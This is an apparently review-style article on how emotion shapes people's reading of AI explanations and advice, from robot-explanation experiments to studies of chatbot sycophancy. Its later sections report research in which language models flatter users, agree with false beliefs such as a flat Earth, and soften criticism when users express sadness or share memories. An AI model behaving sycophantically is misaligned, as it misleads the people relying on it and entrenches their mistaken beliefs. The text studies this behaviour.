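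Frightened people agreed with Flobi more often than happy people did on the faulty feature, but less often where they perceived an error. Both results can be true, because the people who objected may not be the ones who accepted the faulty explanation, and some of them objected to other features. Together, the results don't support the simple view that fear makes people either more willing to accept an AI system's mistakes or more suspicious.

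The result for perceived errors has the same statistical weakness as the earlier tests. The test treats about 160 answers as independent, and the workshop paper doesn't report how many people gave them. If they are all the answers from everyone who objected to something, they come from only 16 people. The p value of .040 could easily rise above .05 if the analysis accounted for several answers coming from the same person.

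### Peaks of arousal during the explanation

Participants understood a feature less well if their faces showed a sudden rise in arousal while Flobi was explaining it. This was the most consistent result, and it was unrelated to the induced emotions.

The researchers measured this with EmoNet, software that estimates arousal from video of a face. They compared each arousal score with the scores in a window of 500 milliseconds, or half a second:

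z = (current arousal − average arousal in the window) / standard deviation in the window

They counted a peak whenever z was above 2.5. If a person's average over the half second is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.02, arousal has to rise above 0.25 to count. If the face is very still and the standard deviation is only 0.004, arousal above 0.21 counts. The *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* builds an explanation system on these results and uses the same rule to catch very brief expressions.

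The rule detects sudden changes in arousal, not its overall level. Someone who is tense throughout the explanation may never show a peak despite a high average, while a relaxed person who raises an eyebrow may show one. Richter and colleagues conclude that too much arousal, or too many bouts of it, hinders understanding, but they measured only the bouts.

Random variation could also produce many of the peaks. If the scores fluctuate around a steady level and follow a bell curve, each one has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding the threshold. A four-second explanation recorded at 25 frames a second gives 100 scores, so the chance of at least one false peak is about 46%. This is only a rough guide, because successive frames of a face are not independent. In the workshop paper, between about 30% and 60% of participants showed a peak, depending on the feature, which is roughly what random variation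 might produce.

The facial measure has also worked poorly in this project. Schütze and colleagues could not learn enough about people's emotional states from their facial expressions, partly because of their head position and partly because they showed little emotion. Heart rate, however, responded to the emotion induction as expected. Richter and colleagues also recorded heart rate variability, but their published results on peaks rely on facial expressions.

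Even so, peaks went with poorer understanding in both versions (p = .015 and .022), after allowing for differences in how much people understood overall and how hard the features were. The odds of understanding a feature were about 36% lower with a peak in the preprint and about 27% lower in the workshop paper. If people would otherwise understand a feature 75% of the time, they would understand it about 66% or 69% of the time with a peak. Random false peaks would normally hide such a link, so they can't easily explain it. The two samples overlap, though, so the second result adds less support than it seems to.

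Whether arousal caused the poor understanding is less clear. Bielefeld University's *Paper accepted at MAI-XAI*, a short announcement of the workshop paper, says that understanding can suffer when arousal occurs during the explanation. But confusion can also cause arousal. A man who hears that his political views make him less open to risk may frown because he can't see the connection, and he will probably struggle to recall it. Restlessness may also make people both move their faces more and listen less carefully.

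Arousal was less strongly related to whether people could name a feature. The preprint found no significant link, and the workshop paper found a weak tendency for people to remember a feature less often after a peak in arousal (p = .090). Participants were better at recalling their sex, health and political orientation, perhaps because these features have short, familiar names. The induced emotions had no detectable effect on recall in either version (p = .69 and .75).

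Aroused people may simply take in less, as Easterbrook's theory suggests, so all of this could happen without confirmation bias. To show confirmation bias, the researchers would have to find that aroused participants' mistakes tended to match their expectations.

If the happy participants had noticed the mistake in the faulty explanation more often, more of them should have looked surprised. There is a hint of this in the preprint, where about 45% of the happy group showed a peak during that explanation, compared with about 25% of the frightened group. These percentages represent about four people in each group. But in the larger sample, the wrongly explained feature was among those with the fewest peaks, and the most striking difference between the groups was for satisfaction with life, which Flobi had explained correctly.

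The researchers have continued to study arousal. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* describes a project running from January 2026 to June 2029 on how people process explanations when they are too aroused or not aroused enough. The university's *Between excitement and composure* reports on the same group's experiment testing whether 73 people followed AI advice.

### Which version of the bias the data could support

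The experiment doesn't pass the minimum test for emotion-induced confirmation bias, because it had no neutral group and the researchers didn't ask people which way they expected each feature to count. But its results fit some versions of the bias better than others.

If the participants had the right idea about how their attitude to the future affects their appetite for risk, the frightened group gave up that idea more readily than the happy group. But if emotion strengthens the defence of an existing belief, frightened people should have resisted an explanation that contradicted what they thought. The result would instead fit the theory that fear makes people unsure of their opinions, and the finding by Bless and colleagues that happy people rely more on what they already know. It would also mean that happiness produced more confirmation bias than fear did.

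But the participants may have started with the wrong idea, since many people would probably guess that someone unsure about the future avoids risks. Richter and colleagues report that research shows the opposite. Flobi's mistake may therefore have sounded more plausible than the truth. In that case the frightened group accepted an explanation that matched its expectations, and the same 80% would be a sign of confirmation bias. We can't tell whether agreeing with Flobi was biased or open-minded without knowing what people expected.

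The experiment can't test whether people were trying to justify their feelings, because the events they recalled had nothing to do with the lottery.

The remaining possibility is that emotion supplied the expectation, which is closest to what Richter and colleagues propose. In this account, fear led people to think that uncertainty makes a person cautious and to answer accordingly. The data are compatible with this but barely support it, since the gap on the one relevant feature could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, fear may have affected only how people guessed after forgetting the explanation, not how they read it.

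The existing answers may allow a rough check. Flobi explained the attitude to the future correctly to a minority of participants. If fear made people expect the opposite, the frightened participants in this minority should have disagreed with Flobi more often than the happy ones. If fear simply made people more likely to accept or remember whatever Flobi said, the frightened participants should have agreed more often. Neither version reports these answers separately, and with so few people the comparison could only be suggestive. A new experiment could deliberately reverse some explanations, chosen at random for each participant.

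## Emotion and the decision to follow AI advice

Someone who is upset may follow an AI system's advice more than usual and show less confirmation bias. Suppose the man with the health app expected good news, and the app tells him to see a doctor. He would put it off if he were calm, but he is frightened and books an appointment that afternoon. Fear has made him more responsive to advice that contradicts what he expected, which is the opposite of confirmation bias.

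The doctor who deferred to the AI system because she felt unsure of herself is a similar case. She gave up her own diagnosis too readily when the system's was different. Counting how often she followed the system would show that she relied on it heavily, but not whether she favoured her own first opinion.

Reliance is also a poor measure of how people read an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they used a prototype that gives advice on shift plans. When the prototype explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. But they didn't accept significantly more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions, even though several said explanations made them more willing to act on it. The researchers think people took the explanation as reassurance and didn't really evaluate it.

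### Anger, gratitude and a stranger's advice

Research on emotion and advice began with human advisers. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, had students estimate the weights of people in three photographs. The students then watched a short film clip and wrote about it or about their day. One clip showed a man being treated unfairly, to make the students angry. Another showed a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, to make them grateful. A neutral group watched fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Everyone then estimated the same weights again, this time with estimates supposedly from another participant.

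The weight of advice differed a lot between the groups, and a second experiment gave almost the same results:

| Feeling | First experiment (109 people) | Second experiment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Grateful students also became more accurate, but only because the advice was good. It was always within 10 pounds of the correct answer, while the students' first guesses were off by more than 20 pounds on average. The students could not have known this, and if the advice had been poor, gratitude would have made their estimates less accurate.

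The angry students stayed closer to their first guesses, seemingly because they trusted the adviser less, though the result resembles confirmation bias. In the second experiment, participants rated the adviser, a stranger, before seeing the estimates, on questions such as whether he or she would repay a $40 loan. Angry people gave lower ratings and grateful people higher ones, and these ratings accounted for most of the difference in how much advice they took. Someone who distrusts an adviser should also be less reassured when the adviser agrees with them. The experiments couldn't detect that, because their measure, the weight of advice, is undefined when the advice equals the first guess.

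Anger and gratitude may not affect trust in a machine the way they affect trust in a person. Gino and Schweitzer cite earlier experiments in which these two emotions, which other people usually cause, affected how much participants trusted someone else, while guilt and pride did not. Gratitude to a colleague might therefore lead someone to put more trust in a virtual robot with a face and a voice, but not in a plain list of risk factors.

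The effects are also surprisingly large. Participants made grateful by a film clip and a few minutes of writing gave the stranger an average trust rating of 4.67 out of 7, compared with 2.84 in the neutral group. The gap is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is larger than the difference in height between men and women.

It may be impossible to check the original data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators record where their data came from, Maurice Schweitzer reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, and that he never had access to the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct (*In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, GBH News, 2025), which she denies (*After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains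 Her Innocence*, Byrne, 2025). This paper was not among the four that the blog Data Colada challenged in 2023, and Schweitzer's entry is not an accusation. But it would be unwise to rely on these numbers until other researchers have repeated the experiments.

### Anxiety, shame and self-doubt

Anxiety seems to have the opposite effect to anger. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments in which anxious people were more likely than people in a neutral state to seek advice and rely on it. Other unpleasant emotions did not have this effect. Anxiety lowered people's self-confidence, which made them turn to others for advice. It also made them worse at processing information, but this did not explain why they took more advice.

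This fits Lerner and Keltner's theory that fear makes people uncertain and anger makes them certain. It also suggests that an anxious user would give up a first opinion more easily than a calm user would, and so show less confirmation bias.

The anxious participants were easier to persuade, but they failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. An anxious user of a health app might follow a mistaken warning as readily as a correct one. That would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't be confirmation bias, because it doesn't depend on what the user expected.

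*Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* argues that anxious people want emotional support as well as information, and that a kind adviser can provide both. If so, they may also follow someone's advice partly for the comfort of having an ally, whatever they think of the reasons given for it.

Gino was an author of the anxiety paper too, so evidence from other researchers is particularly valuable. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2014) ran five experiments to test whether the effect of an emotion depends on both its valence and whether it is about oneself or someone else. *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, a blog post about their research, reports that people took more advice when they felt grateful than when they felt angry, and more when they felt ashamed than when they felt proud:

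| | Feeling about someone else | Feeling about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Gratitude: more advice taken | Pride: less advice taken |
| Unpleasant | Anger: less advice taken | Shame: more advice taken |

Proud people tend to think they know better than the adviser, while ashamed people tend to think the adviser knows better. A designer who knows only that a user feels bad therefore can't tell whether the user will resist advice or accept it too easily.

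### Changing the style of the explanation

After happy and anxious participants made a first lottery choice, Schütze and colleagues also gave them a recommendation and an explanation from a supposed AI system, which a researcher secretly controlled. Only six participants (26%, which implies a total of about 23) changed their choice afterwards, and some of those six moved in the opposite direction to the advice.

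Six changes are too few to tell whether anxious people were easier to persuade than happy ones. Some people who kept their choice may already have agreed with the system.

The researchers concluded that better explanations were needed. *Humans in XAI* randomly assigned 742 people recruited online to one of five explanation styles. The participants made a lottery choice, received advice from a virtual agent called Floka, and chose again. The researchers did not try to change the participants' emotions.

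| Style | What came with Floka's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Transparent | All the features behind it |
| Guided | The three most important features |
| Emotional | No features, but a suggestion that feelings may have influenced the first choice |
| Authoritarian | No features, and a prescriptive tone |
| None | Nothing |

People relied on the advice more with a guided explanation than with a transparent one. The researchers had predicted this, because a long list can overload readers. A regression analysis also showed more reliance with a guided explanation than with none.

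The trust ratings seem to contradict this. Among people who followed the advice, those who had received no explanation trusted Floka more than those who had received a guided, emotional or authoritarian one. Lammert takes this as evidence that trust and reliance are different. They are, but the comparison includes only people who followed the advice. Without an explanation, perhaps only people who already trusted Floka followed its advice. If a good explanation also persuades some sceptics, it will lower the average trust among followers without making anyone trust Floka less.

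### Aroused users and calm users

Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024), in *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, used the same five styles to test whether the styles' effects depend on how people feel. They asked participants about their feelings, then split the group at the median into a more aroused and a less aroused half.

The more aroused half of participants gave more weight to advice with a guided or an emotional explanation than to advice without one. The calmer half gave more weight to advice without an explanation than to advice with a guided one. A similar split by valence showed no consistent effects.

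The researchers assigned explanations at random, so differences between styles within each half are good evidence that the explanations affected reliance. But the researchers did not assign arousal. The more aroused people may have responded better to explanations because they were more interested in the experiment or more eager to win money, so we can't conclude that making a calm person aroused would make guided explanations work better for them.

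Easterbrook's theory of narrowed attention could explain why listing three features suited aroused people, but not why the emotional style did too, since that style listed no features. Perhaps the emotional explanation was more relevant to them. Someone whose heart is racing has some reason to reconsider a decision when told that feelings may have influenced it, while a calm person can reasonably ignore the remark.

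Lammert later found the same pattern in an experiment where she made every participant angry and also tested a nudge to stay neutral. Participants relied on advice more with a guided or an emotional explanation than with none. Because there was no calm group, the experiment can't show whether calm people would have behaved differently. It also doesn't conflict with the finding that anger makes people take less advice, which came from comparing angry people with neutral ones.

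If these results hold up, they count slightly against the idea that arousal increases confirmation bias. The aroused participants gave up more of their first opinion with a guided or an emotional explanation than without one. But some may have done so because they understood the reasons, and others because they were glad to let Floka decide.

### A U-shaped result

Thommes, Lammert and Maurice Pape reported a more complicated pattern in *User Arousal and Advice Taking* (2026). According to Paderborn University, 73 participants first imagined situations meant to put them in different emotional states. Some then worked on a solvable task and others on an impossible one. The researchers measured arousal by asking participants how they felt and recording their heart rates.

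People with high or low arousal were more likely to follow the AI system's recommendations than people with moderate arousal. Pape suggests that moderately aroused people assess recommendations more critically.

In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson found that mice learned a difficult task fastest when the electric shocks for mistakes were of medium strength. Psychologists later argued that people also think best when they are neither sleepy nor panicking. A calm user might accept an AI's advice because checking it seems like too much trouble, while a panicking user might accept it because they can't concentrate well enough to check it.

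The moderately aroused people may have accepted less advice because they examined the recommendations and found them poor, or just because they stuck to their own first choices. The second explanation would mean that confirmation bias was strongest at moderate arousal. To tell which is right, researchers would need to know whether the rejected recommendations were worse than the accepted ones.

The earlier experiment could not have revealed a U-shape, because it divided people into only two groups. Suppose 60% of the calmest third and 60% of the most aroused third accept the advice, but only 40% of the middle third do. Splitting people at the median puts half of the middle third into each group, so acceptance is 53% in both and arousal seems to make no difference.

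"High" arousal may also refer to different levels in the two studies. Thommes and colleagues didn't try to excite anyone in the earlier experiment, so many people in its aroused half may have been only moderately aroused by the standards of the later one. If so, the results are harder to reconcile, because the U-shape implies that moderately aroused people resist advice, but these people relied on it more with a guided explanation than with no explanation. The explanation may have overcome their resistance, or one of the patterns may be due to chance.

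With only 73 people, the U-shape could plausibly be due to chance. If each person made one choice and the middle third had 24 people, the difference in acceptance between that group and everyone else would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The cause of the U-shape is also uncertain. A U-shape requires at least three levels of arousal, but there were only two kinds of task, so the result probably depends at least partly on how aroused people happened to be. The impossible task may also have lowered people's confidence, which could make them more willing to take advice regardless of their heart rate.

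### Feelings caused by the explanation

An explanation can itself make people tense or annoyed. Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2021) analysed the faces of people using AI explanations. When people failed to use an explanation effectively, their eyebrows moved more and software detected more arousal in their faces. The confusion may have come before the arousal, as it may have in the similar link Richter and colleagues found.

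Other researchers have found that explanations of an easy task tend to make people feel worse, while explanations of a difficult task make them feel better. Wrong advice also causes unpleasant feelings, so when irritated users reject advice, their judgment of it may have caused the irritation. This may have happened in Dickinson's gun control task.

Designers can change the tone of an explanation while keeping its content much the same. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested this in three online experiments:

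- People rated how much they wanted to see various films, with AI-generated advertisements for them.
- They gave opinions on controversial questions, such as whether children should have homework, with AI-generated arguments in favour.
- They predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with an AI risk score and the reasons for it.

Participants first did the task without explanations, then with neutral ones, and finally with explanations in a randomly assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. On the controversial questions, tone affected people's answers whatever their age, sex or personality. On the film and reoffending tasks, the effect depended on the reader. Older people were more influenced by tone, and the decisions of very extroverted people did not always match their impressions of the explanations.

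A casual or authoritative phrase adds nothing to the case for homework, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. But these experiments don't show that emotion caused the change in opinion. An authoritative explanation may seem better informed, and a humorous one may be easier to remember, without affecting the reader's mood. The neutral explanations also always came first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the change.

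The experiment on controversial questions could provide more evidence about confirmation bias. All the arguments were on the same side, so they must have agreed with some participants' views and contradicted others'. A humorous tone would have reduced the bias if it made opponents of homework more receptive but had no effect on supporters. If it moved both groups equally toward homework, it would only have been more persuasive.

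The best tone may also depend on how urgent the situation is. *Does Tone Matter?* (2026) reports on recommendations for public transport routes, including an online experiment with 150 people. In urgent situations, people liked humorous and empathetic explanations less than neutral or authoritative ones. Someone about to miss a train probably wants to know the platform, and a joke or an expression of sympathy delays the answer. *Humans in XAI* describes a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot that cited its own expertise than one that gave no explanation.

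### Separating agreement from acceptance

The existing data on Floka may be enough for a first test of whether emotion strengthens confirmation bias. Lammert and colleagues sorted participants into those whose first choice matched the advice, those who changed to it and those who rejected it. They also had everyone report their emotional state and rate the quality of the advice. Unlike the weight of advice, the quality ratings exist even for people who agreed with Floka from the start.

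A reanalysis would compare ratings of matching and contrary advice among calm and aroused people. As in the minimum test for emotion-induced confirmation bias, what matters is whether the gap between the two is larger for aroused people. Some made-up averages on a five-point scale show the difference:

| Group | Advice matched first choice | Advice was contrary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
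| Aroused people, if arousal makes them more trusting | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Aroused people, if arousal strengthens confirmation bias | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The contrary group has to include people who changed their choice and people who didn't. Those who rejected the advice will tend to rate it poorly, so comparing only them with the matching group would exaggerate the gap. The analysis should also account for how far the advice was from the first choice. If aroused people make more extreme choices, Floka's advice will be further from those choices, and they may rate it lower for that reason alone.

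With 742 people divided evenly among the four combinations of arousal and agreement, and ratings that typically vary by about one point, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect the doubling in the table. Within a single explanation style, each combination would have only about 37 people, and the margin would be more than 0.6 points.

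Even a clear result would not show whether arousal caused the larger gap, since nobody assigned it. Nor would it show whether the contrary advice deserved better ratings, because the lottery has no correct answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which examines AI systems that sometimes withhold advice, used a task with correct answers and could therefore separate cases in which the user's first answer was right from those in which it was wrong. It found that withholding advice had a larger effect on experts' later acceptance when their first answer was wrong. The same split in an experiment on fear would show whether frightened people resist contrary advice that would have corrected them, or only advice that would have misled them.

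## When a chatbot agrees with how the user feels

Suppose Marta's colleague presents their joint project to the board and leaves her name off the slides. She is furious and asks a chatbot whether he acted in bad faith. After a few replies, she is sure that he did. She may have read balanced replies in a biased way, or the replies may have favored her suspicion from the start.

This second possibility hardly arose with Flobi, whose explanations did not depend on whether participants felt frightened or happy. But a chatbot responds to what the user writes, and an angry person writes differently from a calm one. The reply can then be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause of sycophancy is training on human ratings, because people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

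Biased reading and biased output can add up. Suppose Marta starts out undecided, and each reply should contain one reason to suspect her colleague and an equally strong reason not to. Anger might make her discount the innocent reasons, so that each reply raises her odds of bad faith by a third. A sycophantic chatbot might play down the innocent reasons and have the same effect on a fair reader. If both happen, her odds rise by 78% with each reply (4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9):

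| | After one reply | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced replies, fair reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced replies, biased reading | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Slanted replies, fair reading | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Slanted replies, biased reading | 64% | 76% | 85% |

The real process could be faster, because her next message will reflect her new opinion. By the third turn she may ask why he feels so threatened by her, which takes his guilt for granted.

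The chatbot also has only her account to work from. If she doesn't mention that he cut everyone's name to save space, even an accurate assessment of that account will be unfair to him. A calm stranger who read the replies could tell whether they are biased against him, but not whether the bias comes from sycophancy or from her one-sided account.

### How a stated feeling changes the answer

Some developers train models to sound warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this training makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content, and trained five models on the warmer versions. They then asked the original and warm models questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

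The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness, but expressing anger or happiness did not change it significantly. The gap was also larger, at 11 points, when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

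Training three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so the warmth probably caused the original loss. Like an incidental emotion, the user's sadness had nothing to do with the questions, but it distorted the model's answers before anyone read them. These figures compare the warm models with the originals, so they don't measure how much sadness affects a model without the extra training.

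Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied questions more like Marta's in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven models first evaluated each narrator as a third party, then replied to the same post as if the narrator were the user. Even without any mention of feelings, the models dropped 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments when they addressed the user.

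Li and colleagues then added a background note about how the user had been feeling. On average, the share of dropped criticisms rose by 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. The increase for loneliness was only about five points larger than for joy. The researchers did not test a neutral note, such as one about a recent house move, so some of the increase may come from mentioning anything personal.

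The baseline figures may also overstate how much the models held back. The researchers asked for an evaluation in the third-party version but sent only the post in the other. A model that responds to a story with sympathy isn't necessarily withholding a judgment, and Marta's direct question might be harder to avoid.

The models also responded to 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. Notes about unpleasant feelings rarely turned disagreement into agreement, but they often led models to avoid taking a side. In cases where GPT-4o had originally disagreed, a note describing an angry user raised its rate of evasive answers by 63 percentage points, though there were fewer than 40 such cases. Claude barely changed.

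Both groups of researchers varied the user's emotion only in the text they gave the models, so nobody had to feel sad or angry. They measured the models' answers.

### Chatbots that remember

Many chatbots store details from earlier conversations. If Marta complained about the same colleague last month, her chatbot may take her side today even if she words the question neutrally.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and made a memory profile from each student's conversations. They then gave five models ten descriptions of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong:

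| Model | Sycophantic replies without memory | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

Knowledge of the user may not explain all of this, because long, unrelated conversations with no personal details also made Gemini 9 points more sycophantic and Llama 15 points more. The researchers did not vary or measure the students' emotions.

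A chatbot's memory can also make users look biased when they aren't. Suppose one person thinks there is a 70% chance that the president's approval rating will rise next month, and another thinks 30%. The chatbot has stored their views and repeats each person's own estimate back to them. The replies contain nothing new, so neither person should change their mind.

But if the first person believes that the chatbot reached 70% independently, she has good reason to become more confident. She multiplies her odds of 7:3 by another 7:3 and gets 84%. By the same reasoning, the second person drops to 16%. To an observer, this looks like confirmation bias, because both people consulted the same chatbot and each became surer of what they already thought. Both mistakenly assumed that the chatbot was independent, but they would have weighed its replies correctly if it had been.

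Thaler and Wang (2026) registered a trial at University College London, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, to test this with 1,000 planned participants. An AI interviewer first asks people about President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, including how they feel about them and whether they expect public approval to rise. Participants then estimate the probability that approval will rise over the next month. Some get help from a chatbot that has access to their interview, some from one that doesn't, and some get no help.

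Thaler and Wang predict that the chatbot's memory will widen the gap between people who expect a rise and people who expect a fall, both in the chatbot's predictions and in the participants' own. They will also generate each prediction again with the opposite memory setting to measure how much the interview changed the answer. The trial has not reported results yet. It doesn't vary emotion, so it can't show whether angry or frightened people are more likely to treat a chatbot's repetition of their own view as evidence.

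Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a similar argument about examples. A user has a hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot would choose its next example, d, without regard to h*. A sycophantic one chooses an example that fits, with probability p(d | h*). The user, who doesn't know this, applies Bayes' rule as usual:

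p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Each example may be true, but it would have fit the hypothesis whether or not the hypothesis was right, so it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is right. If many users pick their hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, the examples appear as often as the users expected, and the average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change. Individual users become more and more certain of their guesses even though the group has learned nothing.

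Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, using a version of the task in which people guess the rule behind 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set that obeyed the rule. Different groups saw different kinds of sets:

| Sets the chatbot showed | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
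|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "increases by two" will see the mistake when shown that a set like 2, 8, 14 fits the rule, but 8, 10, 12 will only make them surer. Sycophancy may not explain why GPT-5.1 gave sets like this, however, because 8, 10, 12 is an obvious choice after 2, 4, 6 whatever the user has guessed. People whose chatbot was instructed to flatter them found the rule more often than the default group (11.8%), although that difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not involve emotion, and it measured users' beliefs.

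Users may also make bolder claims as a conversation goes on. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can grow falsely certain of an idea, because each sycophantic reply encourages a more extreme version of it.

### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people each recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot affirmed what some participants had done and disapproved of what others had done. Those it affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves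 in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

In one of these experiments the researchers also varied the style of the replies, and a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt they were. Together with the study of warm models, this suggests that a friendly tone does little harm by itself, and that the danger comes from the false or one-sided content that can come with it.

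The experiments had no neutral condition, so it isn't clear how far affirmation raised people's opinion of their own conduct and how far disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit support. If Marta's chatbot avoids taking a side, as the models in Li and colleagues' study often did, she may read that as agreement too. Both the evasive reply and her reading of it would then add to her suspicion.

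Recalling a real conflict probably brought back some anger or guilt. But the researchers did not vary participants' emotions, and the article reports no measure of them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views or one that challenged them, while a control group discussed cats and dogs. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

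The third experiment separated facts from validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in beliefs, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. If this also applies to personal conflicts, telling Marta that her anger is understandable may not make her much surer that her colleague acted on purpose. It might even satisfy her wish to justify the anger. Listing his past offences would be more likely to convince her.

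People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This makes the echo problem worse, since someone who thinks a chatbot is impartial has no reason to discount its agreement. Rathje and colleagues measured enjoyment after the conversations but did not put people in different moods beforehand.

Ordinary chatbots seem to do less harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in the political experiments had no effect on attitudes. In their own experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some did not use a chatbot.

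The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

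Of the arguments that took a side, about 38% went against the user's leaning, and some of these were probably new to the user. If it had never occurred to Marta that her colleague was trying to save space, even a brief mention of that possibility could make her less suspicious. But few of the 30 decisions would make anyone angry, and the chatbot could draw on general knowledge about investing or probability, whereas in a personal conflict it has little information beyond the user's account.

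### From feeling to firmer belief

Emotion could strengthen a belief in two steps: the user's feeling slants the answer, and the slanted answer makes the user more certain. The studies cover the two steps separately:

| Study | User's emotion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Varied, but only in the message | Model's answer |
| Li and colleagues | Varied, but only in the text given to the model | Model's answer |
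| Jain and colleagues | Absent | Model's answer |
| Batista and Griffiths | Absent | User's belief |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not varied, no measure reported | User's belief and intentions |
| Rathje and colleagues | Not varied, enjoyment measured afterwards | User's belief |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not varied, enjoyment measured afterwards | User's decisions |

Good evidence supports the first step, at least when someone states the feeling outright, though models differ a lot and all of those tested date from 2025 or earlier. Studies of chatbots made strongly sycophantic support the second step, but the evidence on ordinary chatbots is mixed. None of these studies put people in an emotional state, let a chatbot respond to it and then measured what they believed. They also didn't test whether an angry reader gives a slanted answer more weight than a calm one does.

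Combining separate studies can't fill this gap, because they involve different emotions and different kinds of answers. For example, the clearest loss of accuracy came with sadness, but Marta is angry. Anger mainly made some models more evasive, and nobody has measured how an evasive answer affects an angry person's beliefs.

Researchers could test both steps together by giving participants the same file on a workplace dispute, making half of them angry, and having them all ask a chatbot about it. Each participant would then read a reply to either an angry person's message or a calm person's. If angry and calm participants were equally suspicious before reading, but the angry ones were more suspicious after reading the same replies, that would be evidence of biased reading. If replies to angry messages made even calm readers more suspicious, the anger would have slanted the chatbot's output.

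The experiments on belief were also short, but people may consult a chatbot about the same grievance for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most people who could choose between response styles preferred a sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood. After three weeks with such a chatbot, people were nearly as likely to go to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. A friend who knows Marta's colleague might have told her that he always forgets to say who did the work, even when he did it himself.

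## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

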